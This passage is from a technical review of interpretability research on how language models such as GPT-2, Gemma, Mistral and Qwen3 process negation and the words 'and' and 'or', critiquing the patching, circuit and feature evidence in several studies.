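Al Mofael and colleagues looked for the responsible heads with the ability template, which contrasts phrases such as "can jump" and "cannot jump". They used 1,340 pairs, 268 for each of five forms of negation, and set 402 of them aside for testing. They tested each head by replacing its output at the last token of the negated beginning with its output from the affirmative beginning. The strongest effects came from layers 4 to 6, especially head 11 in layer 5 (L5H11) and head 4 in layer 4 (L4H4). Replacing these heads' outputs raised the score, which the researchers interpret as a drift towards the affirmative.

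The arithmetic does not fit that interpretation. The patches change only the negated run, so a higher score always means that the target has become less probable after the negation. Replacing every internal value in the negated run with its value from the affirmative run would make the two probabilities equal and the score 0. The template's mean score was 0.96 before any intervention, so making the negated run more like the affirmative one should lower it, but patching L5H11 and L4H4 raised it. A single head can shift the score in the opposite direction from a full patch, so these heads could still carry an affirmative signal, but the increase is poor evidence that they do.

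The choice of position also matters. If the target is the verb, the last token before it is "can" in one prompt and part of the negation in the other. The heads' outputs may differ simply because the current word differs, even if attention moved no information about negation.

The researchers next tested the highest-ranked heads on the held-out pairs. Setting these heads' outputs to zero raised the score for all five forms of negation, whereas zeroing random heads had little effect. They then inserted the heads' affirmative outputs into the ablated run, a step they call "rescue", and the score rose further. Al Mofael and colleagues acknowledge that this step does not aim to restore the baseline. It could not, because those outputs did not come from the negated run.

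Overwriting a zeroed output also removes any effect of zeroing it, so the rescue amounts to repeating the original patching experiment on several heads at once. It confirms that the ranking carries over to new sentences built from the same template. A better test of sufficiency would insert the heads' outputs from a negated sentence into a run on an affirmative one and check whether the model behaves as if the sentence were negated.

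The ablation effect reversed on xNot360, a public benchmark of 360 sentence pairs. Ablating eight heads lowered the mean score from 0.762 to 0.755, and the rescue step raised it to 0.764. These shifts are tiny, since a change of 0.007 would move a target's probability from 10% to about 10.07%.

Al Mofael and colleagues contradict their own sign convention when they explain the reversal. They suggest that ablation may help the model respect negation in the template sentences, where the score rose, and slightly hinder it on xNot360, where the score fell. That explanation makes sense only if a higher score means greater sensitivity, as it would with targets like "France". The safest conclusion is that, in one template, some heads in layers 4 to 6 affect the word after a negation more than random heads do.

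### How GPT-2 produces the opposite truth word

Saraipour and Zhang gave GPT-2 Small a task whose answer it cannot copy from the prompt. A typical prompt is "Statement K and statement M are opposites. Statement K is true. Statement M is", and the correct answer is "false". The prompt doesn't contain "not" either, so the task tests the operator NOT rather than the English word. Over 500 prompts, the correct word's logit was on average 1.21 higher than the wrong word's, a difference that makes the correct word about 3.4 times as probable.

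They compared this with a version in which statement M "matches" statement K, so the model only has to repeat the truth word. Here the average logit difference was 1.86. A few heads in layers 7 to 10 attend to "true" and copy it to the last position. These heads alone produced a difference of 1.93, and the MLP layers contributed little.

On the opposite task, another group of heads, including head 7 in layer 10 (L10H7), also attends to "true" but lowers its score. The MLP layers then raise the scores of truth words such as "true" and "false". In the logit lens, "true" is among the lowest-ranked words in the output of L10H7, while "true" and "false" are both near the top after the next MLP layer. For example, if the MLP layers add 5 to both logits and the heads subtract 2 from "true", the logit for "false" ends up 2 higher. Lowering one answer is enough to select the other because there are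 only two possible answers. This is the kind of suppression that Zhou and colleagues contrast with construction.

A circuit made of the suppressing heads and their MLP layers recovered about 85% of the full model's performance. But a NOT gate must also turn false into true, and Saraipour and Zhang found that the model often answered "false" when the prompt already contained "false". The average logit difference can hide this weakness. A model that scored +3 on every prompt with "true" and −0.5 on every prompt with "false" could average 1.25, close to the reported figure, while getting every "false" prompt wrong. The study doesn't report accuracy, so it is unclear how often the model fails this way.

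No identified part of the circuit responds to the word "opposites", either. L10H7 pushes against the correct answer on the matching task too, and ablating it there improves performance. Something must therefore shift the balance from the copying heads to the suppressing heads when the statements are opposites. Saraipour and Zhang found that earlier heads have little influence on the suppressing heads, so this shift remains unexplained. Patching between two prompts that differ only in whether the statements "match" or "differ" could test directly for its source.

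A harder version of the matching task adds an irrelevant statement with the other truth value, such as "Statement R is false". The average logit difference was still 1.31. Heads in layers 0 and 5 link repeated statement names, apparently as a step towards matching each statement with its truth value. But the template always puts the irrelevant truth word second, so the model could also get the right answer by suppressing the most recent truth word.

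The opposite-task circuit nearly matched the full model on two other word pairs, "right/wrong" and "correct/incorrect", but on "positive/negative" its logit difference was 1.01, against 3.00 for the full model. MLP layers mattered for the opposite task in three of the four larger models tested, but only EleutherAI's Pythia 1.4B still depended on suppressing heads. Llama-3.2-1B favoured the wrong answer on average in both the matching task and the opposite task. Other models may therefore produce opposites differently from GPT-2 Small.

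### Why GPT-2 reacts to "not" and still fails at logic

Tariq and colleagues attribute GPT-2 Small's near-random accuracy to bag-of-words heuristics, which means that its answers depend on which words appear and ignore how they fit together. An invented example shows how such a model can be sensitive to "not" and still score at chance:

- The dax is red and the wug is not red.
- The dax is not red and the wug is red.

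The two sentences contain the same words, so a bag-of-words model gives the same answer to "Is the dax red?" after each. It is right for one sentence and wrong for the other, which makes its accuracy over many such pairs exactly 50%. The model still passes a sensitivity test, because deleting "not" changes the set of words and therefore its predictions.

The Negation Effect Score cannot detect this failure, because each sentence has only one claim for the negation to apply to. Scores could also be large just because different verbs tend to follow "can" and "cannot" in ordinary text. The basic opposite task does not test for this failure either. Its prompts contain one truth word and allow two answers, so the model can answer correctly without identifying which statement the negation applies to.

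The two head-level studies of GPT-2 also identify different heads as important, partly because their methods differ. Neither L5H11 nor L4H4 is among the main heads in the true/false circuits. Al Mofael and colleagues measured any effect that a head had through the rest of the model, while Saraipour and Zhang began with heads that affect the logits directly, which favours later layers. The earlier heads could feed into the later ones, but neither study tested that connection.

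### Negation features in Gemma-2-27B

After GPT-2 Small performed poorly, Tariq and colleagues tested Google's Gemma-2-27B, which has more than 200 times as many parameters, on sentences with invented words. A model may associate "amphibian" with "frog" so strongly that "not" fails to override the association. It has no such associations for an invented word like "dax", so a correct answer is better evidence that the model has applied the negation.

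In Gemma-2-27B, a small set of sparse autoencoder features at layer 10, early in the model's 46 layers, responded to "no", "never", "fail" and the prefix "un-". Intervening on these features inverted the model's answer. Ablating features in early layers weakened downstream representations by about 40%, which is a measure of internal activity, not accuracy. Since about 60% remained, other features or the autoencoders' reconstruction error probably carry some of the information.

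Tariq and colleagues conclude that the layer-10 features act as general semantic operators and do more than detect particular words. The range of cues supports part of this claim, because a detector for the word "not" would miss "fail" and "un-". But the features could still indicate that a negative expression is present without representing what it applies to. Double negation would help to test this. In "The dax never fails to glow", a cue detector should respond to both "never" and "fails", whereas a representation of the sentence's overall polarity should be affirmative.

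Features can look more abstract than they are. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined features that were more active on reasoning than on other text. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, 45 to 90% of these features became active when the researchers inserted a few associated words into text without reasoning. English nearly always marks negation, unlike reasoning, with particular words or prefixes, so we would expect a negation feature to respond to them. Phrases such as "not only" and "why not?" would be more revealing, because they contain the cue but do not simply deny a claim.

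An automatic label is not enough to establish what a feature represents. Neuronpedia, an online database, labels one layer-10 feature in Gemma-2-27B "not, no, never, cannot". It gives another feature in the same layer two labels, one that mentions negation and one that describes common function words such as "a", "it" and "is". Tariq and colleagues may not have used either feature.

A feature that controls the output is not necessarily an operator either. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) added or subtracted the direction of a single feature while models translated short sentences. In Gemma-3-4B, this added or removed negation in 91 to 97% of eligible test sentences from English, Vietnamese, French and Chinese. The feature is mostly active on negation markers themselves, so a word detector can reverse the meaning of a translation if later layers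 use its output. In Llama-3.1-8B, the selected feature instead responds to words in negated contexts, and success rates were 57 to 92%.

The six models that Nguyen and colleagues studied sometimes translated a negated Chinese sentence with a word such as "unwilling" instead of an explicit negator. The researchers reversed the meaning in 68% of these 44 cases by subtracting a broader negation direction, calculated from the average difference between negated and affirmative sentences. This fits the finding that "un-" shares features with other negators in Gemma-2-27B, although the Chinese sentences contained explicit negation.

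Without intervention, the models almost always preserved negation in translation. Yet Gemma-3-4B, one of these models, failed most of the negated questions set by Yoon and colleagues. A translator can put "not" in the corresponding place in another language without working out what would make the negated statement true.

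## How Gemma-2 and Mistral-7B use "and" and "or" in a rule

The words "and" and "or" fit into nearly the same places in a sentence, so a model that learns only from text has fewer clues for telling them apart than for telling either from "not". *AND does not mean OR* (Traylor, Feiman and Pavlick, 2021) tested whether text alone could teach the difference. It trained small language models on formulas such as "(a AND (NOT b))", with five interchangeable symbols for each operator. If a model had learned the meanings, its embeddings of the five AND symbols should have been similar to each other and different from those of the five OR symbols.

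The models mostly failed this test. Traylor and colleagues used four kinds of training text:

- any grammatical formula
- only formulas that could be true
- the shortest formula that was true in two given situations and false in two others
- formulas that could be true, each followed by the truth values of its variables

A model cannot learn the difference between AND and OR from grammatical formulas alone, because both operators follow the same grammatical rules. Leaving out formulas that can never be true gives a slight hint, since "a OR (NOT a)" can then appear but "a AND (NOT a)" cannot. Nearly all the models separated NOT from the other operators, probably because it takes one input instead of two. Only a small transformer trained on formulas together with their truth values fully separated AND from OR.

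These results are weak evidence about current models. The networks had fewer than 600,000 parameters, and Traylor and colleagues examined only word embeddings, noting that a model might encode the difference between "and" and "or" in later layers. Ordinary English also offers many more clues to this difference than their formulas did. For a large language model, the harder question is how the difference affects the model's answer.

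### A proof whose first word depends on the operator

Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Solve Propositional Logic Problems*, devised a task in which this difference can change the first word of the answer. They presented a later version of the study, *A Implies B*, at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. A typical problem has three parts:

- The rules are "A or B implies C" and "D implies E".
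- The facts are that A is true, B is false and D is true.
- The question asks for the truth value of C.

The model has to write the shortest proof and then a verdict on C. Here the proof begins "A is true", because one true premise makes an "or" true. Changing the rule to "A and B implies C" changes the first word of the proof from A to B. The proof then begins "B is false", because one false premise makes an "and" false.

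| Facts | Cited for "A or B" | Verdict on C | Cited for "A and B" | Verdict on C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both true | Either one | True | Both | True |
| A true, B false | A is true | True | B is false | Undetermined |
| Both false | Both | Undetermined | Either one | Undetermined |

When A and B are both false, the correct answer for C under classical logic is "undetermined". An implication is false only when its premise is true and its conclusion is false, so "A or B implies C" holds whether or not C is true. A model that answered "false" would be treating the rule as "C if and only if A or B", as people often do in conversation.

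The table also shows why the first word is a better place than the verdict to study the operator. In every case, C is true if the cited facts are true, and undetermined if they are false. Once the model has written the right facts, it could produce the verdict from them without using "and" or "or" again. Before the first word, it has no written reasoning and must use the operator to choose a fact.

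That choice depends on the combination of operator and facts. When A is true and B is false, the correct choice is A for "or" and B for "and". When A is false and B is true, it is B for "or" and A for "and". As with "not" in the amphibian prompt, the model cannot get the answer by adding up separate contributions.

Hong and colleagues put worked examples before each problem, six for Mistral-7B and four for Gemma-2-9B. Across 400 problems, Mistral was right 96% of the time on questions about the simple rule and 70% of the time on questions about the "or" rule. Gemma-2-9B scored above 83% overall. For Gemma-2-27B, they report 86% accuracy in one place and describe it as nearly perfect in another.

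The circuits for Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B come from problems that use "or" but not "and". A model could solve these problems by finding the rule about C and citing whichever premise is true, without using the word "or". The 27-billion-parameter model had to handle both words, so the evidence from it is more relevant here.

### Four families of heads in Gemma-2-9B

Hong and colleagues used pairs of prompts that differed only in the question to look for the circuit. When the question is about C, the proof starts with A, and when it is about E, the proof starts with D. They patched attention heads between the two prompts and kept those that most changed the model's preference. In Gemma-2-9B, this left 13 of the 672 heads.

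A head chooses where to read by comparing a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each earlier position. The better the match, the more attention that earlier position receives. Hong and colleagues sorted the 13 heads into four families according to where they attend:

1. **Locating the rule.** At the letter C in the question, heads L19H11, L21H7, L22H5 and L23H12 attend to the conclusion of "A or B implies C" and to the full stop after it.
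2. **Moving the rule.** At the last position before the answer, heads L20H7, L23H6 and L24H15 attend to the question's C and the two tokens after it. They copy information about the rule from there.
3. **Processing the facts.** At the same last position, heads L24H5, L25H7, L26H0 and L26H12 attend to the relevant fact, "A is true". Two of them, L24H5 and L25H7, also attend to the question's C and to the last position itself.
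4. **Deciding.** Heads L28H12 and L30H9 attend to the letter A, both in the rule and in the facts, and to little else.

Mistral-7B has the same four families of heads, some of them very selective. Excluding attention to the worked examples, L12H9 puts 93% of its attention on the conclusion of the correct rule. The mover head L13H11 puts 54% on the letter in the question, about ten times as much as on any other token. Gemma's mover heads spread their attention a little more widely.

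The four steps overlap in Gemma. The mover head L20H7 comes before three of the four locating heads, so L19H11 is the only locating head whose information it can pass on. Later mover heads can use information from more of the locating heads.

Attention patterns suggested these roles, and further patching experiments supported them. To test the locating heads, Hong and colleagues swapped the order of the two rules, which leaves the answer unchanged. They then patched only the key vectors in the rules section, so that a head that locates the rule about C would attend to the other rule instead. Patching the locating heads' keys had some of the largest effects in Gemma, and Mistral's locating heads also stood out.

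For the remaining families, the researchers swapped the truth values of A and B, which changes the first word of an "or" proof from A to B. In Mistral, patching the keys shared by heads 12 to 15 of layer 16 moved the model about a third of the way towards B, and no other set of keys had a comparable effect. These four heads include two of the fact-processing heads.

In Mistral, by contrast, changing the decision heads' keys in the facts section had little effect, but changing the query vector of L19H8 moved the model more than a quarter of the way towards B. Earlier parts of the model apparently supply information about which letter to look for, and the decision heads find that letter and copy it without reading the truth values themselves. Most of the choice between A and B must therefore happen before these heads write their output.

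Mistral's fact-processing heads also tend to attend less to false facts. This helps with "or", but with "and" the model has to cite the false fact. The same heads would have to behave differently to solve the "and" version, and the experiments on "or" cannot show whether they do.

### What the 13 heads account for

To test the whole circuit, Hong and colleagues froze every attention head outside it at its values from prompts that asked the other question, so that only the circuit's heads could respond to the question in the current prompt. The table gives the resulting logit difference as a fraction of its normal value.

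| Heads free to respond | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Full circuit | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Circuit without locating heads | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| Circuit without mover heads | −0.40 | −0.99 |
| Circuit without fact-processing heads | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| Circuit without decision heads | −1.11 | −0.89 |

If the question is about C, a value of 1 means the model prefers A to D as strongly as usual. A value of −1 means it prefers D to A just as strongly, as if the question were still about E. The 13 Gemma heads recover 94% of the normal preference. Without the locating or decision heads, the model answers the wrong question. When the fact-processing heads are frozen, Gemma still slightly prefers A, so these heads matter less in Gemma.

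The test is good evidence that these heads help the model get from the question to the right rule and the right answer, but it provides little evidence about how the model handles "or". It compares A with D, which belong to different rules, rather than A with B. The two prompts are also identical up to the letter in the question, so anything the model computed about "A or B" before that point is the same in both and stays intact when the other heads are frozen. Even a head that did all the processing of "or" at an earlier position could therefore be missing from the circuit.

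Hong and colleagues let the MLP layers run normally throughout the test. They treated these layers as part of the path between heads, and patching them had relatively little effect. Even so, the test shows only that the 13 heads are sufficient when all the MLP layers also run normally.

### The logical-operator heads of Gemma-2-27B

In the experiment on Gemma-2-27B, Hong and colleagues changed the operator. They always asked about the rule with two premises, one true and one false, so that each version had a single correct first word. They then took pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the rule used "and" or "or", patched each head's output from the question onwards, and measured the logit difference between A and B.

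Many of the heads that affected this difference were movers and decision heads. Two others, which Hong and colleagues call logical-operator heads (L23H13 and L23H31), attended to the queried rule, specifically to its "and" or "or". Their attention patterns differed when the question concerned the simple rule "D implies E", which has neither word.

Path patching gave an idea of what comes before and after them. Of the heads that respond to the operator, L23H13 and L23H31 had the strongest direct effects on the decision heads. They in turn received strong direct effects from L20H16 and L22H13, which also attend to the operator word. These two earlier heads attend to some of the facts, but not consistently to the correct one. Hong and colleagues therefore suggest that their main job is to tell later heads which operator the rule contains. In outline, the route is:

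operator word → L20H16 and L22H13 → L23H13 and L23H31 → decision heads

The swap test is the study's best evidence that a model represents the operator and uses it. The prompts differ by one word, and copying the output of particular heads from one to the other shifts the model's preference between the two premises. The same heads attend to "or", but that alone would be weak evidence, since a head can attend to a word without affecting the answer.

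Hong and colleagues caution that this part of their work is less exhaustive because their computing budget was limited. The attention patterns of the logical-operator heads were hard to summarise, so they show examples instead of averages, and it is unclear how consistently the heads attend to "and" and "or". The rules also express the operators only with these two words, so the test can't distinguish a head that detects the words from one that represents the operator more abstractly. Rewording the rule as "C follows if at least one of A and B is true" would help to distinguish them, because that sentence contains "and" but calls for OR.

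Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B may have such heads too, but problems that always use "or" can't reveal them. The 27B model does seem to be organised somewhat differently. Several of its fact-processing heads affect the output directly, whereas those in the 9B model mostly act through the decision heads.

### Lazy reasoning and a three-layer model

Hong and colleagues describe the pretrained models' reasoning as lazy, meaning that the models do little with the rules and facts until the question appears. In Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, processing the facts seems to depend on finding the relevant rule first. Another model might work out its answers about both C and E in advance, then look up the one the question requires.

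The main patching experiments cannot rule out that the model prepares for both questions in advance, because that preparation would be the same in both prompts. The truth-value swap tests this further. In Mistral, changing the query or value vectors of single heads within the facts section had little effect on the answer. If one of those heads had been comparing the facts in advance, changing its query vectors might have affected the answer. But other heads may have compensated, so this result only modestly supports lazy reasoning.

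The researchers had expected a different result because they had also studied small transformers trained only on this kind of problem. The smallest model that reached 100% accuracy in every training run had three layers, with three attention heads in each, and no MLP layers. The problems it solved had longer chains, such as "K implies D", "V implies E" and "D or E implies A", so an answer about A had to start with K or V.

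After two layers of this model, a linear probe at the position before the answer identified the operator with over 98% accuracy. A second probe, trained to predict the first word of the proof, always predicted a true letter for "or" and a false letter for "and", though not always one from the right rule. After the third attention layer, a probe predicted the correct letter every time. The small model appears to select facts by truth value before identifying which ones belong to the rule, while the pretrained models find the rule first.

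The small model also uses this information. When Hong and colleagues replaced the vector at the answer position after layer 2 with one from a prompt that had the opposite operator, accuracy fell from 100% to about 71%. A perfectly successful swap would be expected to lower accuracy only to about 50%, because "and" and "or" require different first letters only when one premise is true and the other false, which is the case in half of the problems when the facts are chosen at random.

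Layer 2 also signals which kind of rule the question concerns. For a simple chain, it adds a vector at the question's letter that makes layer 3 put over 90% of its attention there, where the answer is already available. For the rule with an operator, layer 3 puts under 5% of its attention there and attends to the rules and facts instead. When the question was about a simple chain, subtracting the average signal for simple chains made the model consistently give the first letter for the operator rule.

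The contrast with Gemma and Mistral suggests, but does not show, that lazy reasoning comes from pretraining. The small model also differs from them in having only three layers and no MLPs, and in solving longer problems. Hong and colleagues also relied heavily on probes for the small model and on patching for the large ones. A probe might find a similar partial answer in Gemma, particularly since the small model's partial answer appears at a position after the question and so could also have been computed late.

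### Do attention patterns show where the choice is made?

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their circuit analysis relies mostly on attention patterns. An attention pattern shows which positions a head reads from, but not what information it takes from them or why. According to *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026), researchers have argued about using such patterns as explanations since at least 2019, when Jain and Wallace found that attention weights correlated poorly with how much each input mattered.

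An earlier head may have copied information about "or" to the rule's conclusion or to the full stop, where models often store information about the sentence before it. Gemma-2-9B's locating heads attend to both places, so they could pick up the operator without attending to the word "or" itself.

Attention could nevertheless do part of the logical work, because the weights depend on the product of two vectors. Suppose a head's query contains +1 for "or" and −1 for "and", and the key at each fact contains +1 for true and −1 for false. Multiplying them gives:

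| Word in the rule | Score for "A is true" | Score for "B is false" | Fact chosen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| or | +1 | −1 | A |
| and | −1 | +1 | B |

A head like this would choose the right premise without an MLP layer. The route in Gemma-2-27B could work this way, with L20H16 and L22H13 supplying the operator signal that L23H13 and L23H31 use to select a fact. But the two later heads could equally pass on the operator and leave the selection to an MLP layer or the decision heads.

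The original swap test cannot distinguish these possibilities, because the operator and the correct letter change together. A test that changes the operator but keeps the correct letter the same would distinguish them. This test would patch the output of L23H13 and L23H31 from an "and" prompt, where A is true and B is false, into an "or" prompt, where A is false and B is true. The correct first word is B in both prompts. If the heads carry only the operator, the patched model should apply "and" and switch to A, the false premise in the "or" prompt. If they carry the chosen letter, it should stay with B.

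Even a head that chose the correct premise would only be finding the fact that determines the operator's value, which is not quite the same as computing AND or OR. In the swap test, one premise is always true and the other false, so "or" always yields true and "and" always yields false. A model could therefore get the result from the operator word alone. Testing the full truth table would require prompts in which both premises are true or both are false, and a measure based on the verdict as well as the first word.

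Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, come closer to testing one part of that table. They studied five other models that wrote out their reasoning step by step, using rules that needed either one premise or two. After choosing a premise, a model had to decide whether to apply a rule or add a second premise. This resembles an "and" rule, which requires both premises. Patching about 3% of the heads at this decision restored roughly 60 to 85% of the logit difference, compared with nearly all of it for choosing a premise or a rule. The heads that read the facts and rules came earlier, and their effects were more spread out for most kinds of information. As in the work on Gemma and Mistral, the researchers concentrated on attention heads, so the model could still be using an MLP layer to register that both premises are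 present.

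## Eleven logical rules in Qwen3, Llama-3.1 and Mistral

*A Implies B* examined circuits for rules with a single "and" or "or". In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) used a wider range of expressions, many of which also contain NOT. They focused more on how the computation is spread across layers and token positions than on finding the few heads behind one behaviour. They studied Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, and the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

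### The problems in PropLogic-MI

Their dataset, PropLogic-MI, covers 11 kinds of logical rule. Besides De Morgan's laws, these include:

- Commutativity: "A and B" has the same value as "B and A".
- Distributivity: "A and (B or C)" has the same value as "(A and B) or (A and C)".
- Identity: "A and True" has the same value as A.

The rule names describe the form of each expression, and the model does not have to recognise the law to solve the problem. For example, a De Morgan problem asks for the value of (¬A or ¬B), where ¬ means NOT. The model can work this out from the values of A and B without knowing that the expression is equivalent to ¬(A and B). Success on all 11 kinds of problem would therefore show that a model can evaluate many forms of expression, but not that it knows the 11 laws.

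The paper's main example is "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is". Here ¬A is false and ¬B is true, so C is true. Changing B to True gives the corrupted prompt, whose correct answer is "False".

This is a one-step problem, because the answer follows directly from the stated facts. A two-step problem needs an intermediate value. In "A is True, B is A and True, C is False, B and C is", the model has to work out that B is true before it can tell that "B and C" is false. The dataset has 9,523 one-step and 10,477 two-step pairs, and the model must always give the truth value without writing out any reasoning first.

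Each problem comes in two orders, with either the facts or the expression first. The internal experiments use only pairs on which the model answers both the clean and the corrupted prompt correctly.

| Model | Clean prompt correct, facts first (%) | Both correct, facts first (%) | Clean prompt correct, expression first (%) | Both correct, expression first (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.0 | 75.4 | 74.2 | 53.9 |
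| Qwen3-14B | 87.4 | 76.6 | 74.4 | 52.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.9 | 38.4 | 60.3 | 37.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.1 | 35.1 | 66.7 | 40.0 |

Random guessing would get both prompts right in 25% of pairs, so Llama and Mistral are not far above chance. When the facts came first and Mistral answered the clean prompt correctly, it also answered the corrupted prompt correctly only 54% of the time, compared with 87% for Qwen3-8B. Mistral's "solved" pairs therefore probably include many lucky answers, which could obscure any pattern in its internals. Chen and colleagues limit their claims to successful reasoning and do not explain how the models fail.

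### Facts, then expression, then query

To find out at which layers each part of the prompt matters, the researchers divided it into three blocks: the facts, the expression and the query ("C is"). At each layer, they replaced the attention outputs, the MLP outputs or both for one block with an average over the prompt's tokens.

Ablating the facts did the most damage in early layers, ablating the expression in middle layers, and ablating the query in late layers. Chen and colleagues call this staged computation. The claim is only about the order in which the effects are concentrated, because the stages overlap and a few early layers matter for all three blocks. The order was the same in all four models. It also held on two-step problems, although their later processing was more spread out. Llama and Mistral reached the facts and expression stages earlier than the Qwen models and depended more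 on the query.

The order also stayed the same, with the facts stage first, when the expression came before the facts in the prompt. The facts stage moved one or two layers later and the other stages moved a few layers earlier. Chen and colleagues conclude that the order comes from the model and not from the layout of the prompt.

Part of this order would appear in almost any transformer on almost any task, because only the vector at the last position produces the answer, so the query block has to dominate by the final layers. The order of the facts and the expression is more informative, because the facts have their main effect first even when the expression comes first in the prompt.

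### Information at the ends of clauses

The next experiment patched the residual stream one token position at a time, from the clean run into the corrupted one. Chen and colleagues measured the change in the probability of the correct answer minus the probability of the wrong one. With the facts first, three kinds of token accounted for most of the effect:

| Layers | Token with the largest effect | In the example |
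| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | Truth value in a fact | "False" in "B is False" |
| Middle | Last token of the expression | ")" |
| Late | Last token of the query | "is" |

The researchers conclude that information gathers at tokens that close a segment of the prompt. Their best evidence is the closing bracket. Although the token itself contains no information about A or B, restoring its vector in the middle layers moves the model back towards the right answer.

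The other two tokens are weaker evidence. The final "is" has to matter in late layers because the answer comes from that position. The truth value is the only word that differs between the two prompts, so restoring it at the input recreates the clean run exactly. It is also the last word of its clause. Wording the fact as "False is the value of B" would separate the two explanations by moving the truth value away from the end of the clause.

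The bracket result cannot be repeated when the expression comes first. This kind of transformer processes text from left to right, so the vectors in the expression are identical in both runs and patching them changes nothing.

The pattern may not hold for every model either. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) tested full stops and question marks by setting token vectors to zero. In GPT-2's later layers, these marks alone held enough information to answer the question, and the model did badly without them. In Gemma, the marks alone were sufficient in three layers, but they weren't necessary in those layers.

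### Returning to the facts

Chen and colleagues found signs that the models go back to the original truth-value tokens, rather than relying only on copies made early on at other positions. They call this fact retrospection.

When the expression comes before the facts and the final token is left out of the analysis, the effect of patching the truth values falls in the middle layers while the effect of patching variable names rises. The researchers interpret this as attention heads looking up each variable's value and copying it to the variable's name. But the names inside the expression come before the facts, so they cannot receive any values. The rise must come from names later in the prompt, such as the B that follows "A is True", so it is not direct evidence that the model looks up the A and B in the expression.

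How a model finds the right value is a separate question. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) studied how nine models retrieve an item paired with another item earlier in the prompt. The models combined three mechanisms: a positional one, which uses the item's place in the sequence; a lexical one, which uses the word it is paired with; and a reflexive one, which points directly to the item. The positional mechanism was unreliable in the middle of a long list. In the main PropLogic-MI example, A comes before B in both the facts and the expression, so looking up values by position or by name would give the same result.

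The other sign is that fact tokens still affect the answer in late layers on harder problems. The mean correlation between difficulty and this late effect was 0.449 (p = 0.0004), so difficulty accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the effect.

The late effect may also come from the model reading a fact late for the first time, rather than returning to it. In the two-step example, the model doesn't need the value of C until it has worked out B. Measuring each fact separately would help, because a late effect from "A is True", which the model needs for the first step, would be better evidence of a return than a late effect from "C is False".

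### Splitting, transmission and fact-retrieval heads

Chen and colleagues then looked for the attention heads behind these patterns. They sorted heads into three roles according to where they attend:

- Splitting heads attend to the commas between clauses and are mostly in early layers.
- Transmission heads move information within a clause or expression towards its end, and appear throughout much of the model.
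- Fact-retrieval heads attend from the expression or the query back to "True" and "False", mostly in middle and late layers.

In Qwen3-8B, for example, L1H13 is a splitting head, L8H11 a transmission head and L27H19 a fact-retrieval head.

The researchers tested the roles by ablating increasing numbers of heads from each group and comparing the damage with that from ablating randomly chosen heads. The roles separated most clearly in Qwen3, but even there their ranking was not completely consistent. Chen and colleagues report that fact-retrieval heads matter more than transmission heads, but in Qwen3-14B, when the facts came first, ablating 8 or 16 transmission heads did more damage.

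In Llama, the researchers could still assign heads to the three roles, but ablating a moderate number from any of them reduced accuracy to about the same low level. In Mistral, ablating these heads severely damaged performance, but the comparison with random heads did not cleanly isolate their roles. These two models also solved the fewest pairs, so the weaker separation between roles could reflect a different organisation or less reliable reasoning.

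In Qwen3, too, some heads fit several roles at once, according to an earlier version of the paper that covered only the Qwen models. L0H19, for example, marks the boundaries between clauses and links words within them. Nguyen and colleagues likewise found that many heads in their deductive reasoning circuits performed several sub-tasks.

The earlier version also examined problems that the models got wrong. On these problems, splitting heads still attended to commas, and fact-retrieval heads still attended to truth values. The models answered some of these problems correctly when they could write out their reasoning. If the heads attend to the same places whether the answer is right or wrong, their attention patterns alone cannot explain how the model evaluates the expression.

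MLP layers may supply the rest of the explanation. Ablating them produced the same order of stages as ablating attention, so they affect the answer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments show when MLP layers matter but not how these layers bind variables to values or compute Boolean operators. They also cannot rule out that the models use statistical shortcuts that only approximate the logic.

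### Does the model carry a fact or a result?

The main limit of this study, as evidence about logical words, is that only 192 of its 20,000 prompt pairs (under 1%) change the expression. The rest change only the facts.

In the main example, A is true and the expression is (¬A or ¬B) in both prompts, so C is always the opposite of B. A vector that carries "B is false" and one that carries "C is true" would change together, so patching can't distinguish them. The experiment traces information from "False" to the closing bracket and then to "is", but it doesn't show where along the way the model applies "or". Patching the operator token has little effect, but the word is the same in both prompts, so this result doesn't show that the model doesn't use it.

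Correct answers also do not show which operator the model computes. The expression (¬A or ¬B) is false only when A and B are both true. A model that computed XOR, answering "True" only when A and B differ, would get both prompts in the main example right and make a mistake only when A and B are both false. Keeping only solved pairs would remove those mistakes and leave the pairs on which XOR gives the right answer.

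A small experiment in the earlier version comes closer to separating facts from results. For one prompt in Qwen3-8B, the researchers changed B, A or both, then patched the clean vector at the final "is" into each altered run. The table shows the average shift in the logit difference across late layers.

| Change to "A is True, B is False" | Correct value of (¬A or ¬B) | Size of shift |
| --- | --- | --- |
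| B becomes true | False | 2.0 |
| A becomes false | True | 0.8 |
| Both change | True | 2.5 |

The correct answer to the clean prompt is "True", and only changing B alone alters it. Changing both facts leaves the answer the same but produces the largest shift. If the late vector at "is" carried only a true/false result, that shift should have been close to zero. Chen and colleagues emphasise that the late effect at "is" appears in all three cases, but the sizes suggest that the model's preference also depends on which fact is true. This is only one prompt, and the model may have answered some of the altered versions wrongly.

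Heimersheim and Nanda recommend considering everything that can vary in a task and using several sets of corrupted prompts if necessary. For a logical expression, that means varying the operator as well as the facts. The operator-swap test in *A Implies B* can find parts of the model that carry the operator, which changing the facts cannot do. But like changing the facts, swapping the operator changes the answer along with the input.

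Changing the facts and the operator together would give a stronger test. Suppose a researcher saves the vector at the closing bracket from a prompt with A true, B false and the expression (¬A or ¬B), which is true. The researcher then inserts it into a prompt with A and B both true and the expression (¬A and ¬B), which is false. The model's answer would depend on what the vector carries:

| What the inserted vector carries | What the model then evaluates | Answer |
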